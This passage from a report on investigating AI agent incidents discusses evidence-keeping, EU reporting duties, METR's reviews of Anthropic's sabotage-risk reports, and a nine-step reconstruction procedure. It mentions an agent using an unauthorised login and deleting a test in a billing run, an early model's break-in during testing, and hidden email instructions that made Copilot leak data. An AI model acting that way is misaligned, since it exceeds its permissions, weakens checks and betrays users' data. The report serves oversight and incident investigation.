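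A cognitive error in this framework is a visible flaw in what the agent did, and the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind. An investigator can therefore record that the agent used a login nobody had given it without first determining what it believed about permission. That would have been a safer starting point for Anthropic's July report. The framework relies on reasoning text as evidence for all three kinds of cause, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always match the reasoning that led to an action.

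Investigators need more than the conversation to test possible causes. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep the exact model version, its settings, a history of changes, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software. They also ask for a description of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For the billing run, that would include a copy of the test folder from before action 35. Without it, an investigator might know that a test had disappeared but not what it had checked.

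One case study shows that public accounts of an incident can leave its cause unclear. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. The model might have mistaken the hidden instructions for a user's request, or it might have recognised them and complied anyway, and each fault would need a different repair. Public notices explained the weakness but didn't include the logs or reasoning text needed to tell which had happened.

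### What the law requires

Legal duties to report AI incidents are fairly new. The EU AI Act requires providers of systems with what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that it also requires documentation of a general-purpose system's design, training and evaluation, which investigators could use. A 2025 draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act would also require companies that signed it to give the authorities an analysis of root causes and the chain of events, "as far as it is reconstructable". When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU hadn't explained how to carry out such an analysis or what information to base it on.

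The words "as far as it is reconstructable" are reasonable, since nobody can report what no longer exists. But a company that kept few logs would have less to report, so a duty to report works best alongside a duty to keep records. The provider, whose conduct is in question, also writes the report. An authority that can't obtain the underlying logs would have the same difficulty as the regulators who had only Cruise's written narrative.

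Ezell and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which seldom include activity logs or reasoning text. The databases can show which kinds of incident are in the news, but usually not why a particular agent did what it did.

### Reviewing a report is a different job

A board may mistake an outside review of a developer's own risk report for an independent investigation. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy. In the later of two reviews, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but considered several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. In May, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research,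 again after seeing material that wasn't public.

These reviews can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer starts from the developer's case and checks whether the evidence supports it. An investigator doing a reconstruction starts from an event instead, and may find that the developer asked the wrong question or didn't know about the most important evidence.

In its review of Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Five months later, Anthropic found out about the January break-in by an early version of the same model. This doesn't contradict METR, because the break-in happened during a test, not in public use. But it was clearly relevant to the model's willingness to cause harm, and neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account in March unless someone had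 first searched the transcripts.

### A working procedure and its costs

An organisation could combine these methods as follows.

1. Copy the logs, messages and files to storage where neither the system nor the team responsible for it can change them, and do so before anyone repairs the affected machines. Save the model version, its settings and the state of its tools too.
2. Ask outsiders for their own records. The victim of an attack, a cloud provider or the owner of a database may have logs that the system never touched.
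3. List every run that could have been involved, including runs that supposedly had no access to the systems in question. Pick about 100 items at random from a separate record and trace each one to a run on the list. If many lead nowhere, find the missing runs before reading further.
4. Build a timeline from actions and their results, and mark any point that rests only on the system's reasoning text.
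5. Work backwards from the damage by hand, checking the passages that any AI analyst cites.
6. Read a random sample of the other runs, including some that an AI analyst has cleared, to estimate how common the behaviour is.
7. If the decision depends on the cause, rerun the model from the key moments with one detail changed at a time.
8. Read the system's own account last. Compare each factual claim with the timeline, and label claims about beliefs or intentions as unproven unless the reruns support them.
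9. Give the deciders the timeline with references to the record, a list of what is missing, and a statement of who set the dates, selected the data and removed text.

Reading the system's account last may slow the work, so a large team could have one or two people read it early and tell the others only where to look.

Rebuilding the record of a big incident takes a lot of time and money. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did a good deal of writing elsewhere, and published four weeks after the agreement. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's second search would have cost about $2.8 billion, so a company can afford that depth only for a small part of what it stores. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' rate limit on its model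 tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

Keeping complete logs is risky because they can contain private conversations and passwords, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief could steal. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and sharing the full versions only with investigators who ask for them. Investigations can also be slow. METR expects a thorough one to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. In the meantime, the people judging the system may have to restrict it without knowing why it acted as it did.

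Most cases are much smaller than this. The billing run has 40 actions, so an engineer could read all of them instead of sampling. The engineer could then check the login against the customer database's log and restore the deleted test to see whether refunds still keep their original date. If the company had saved a copy of the test folder, the job would probably take an afternoon.
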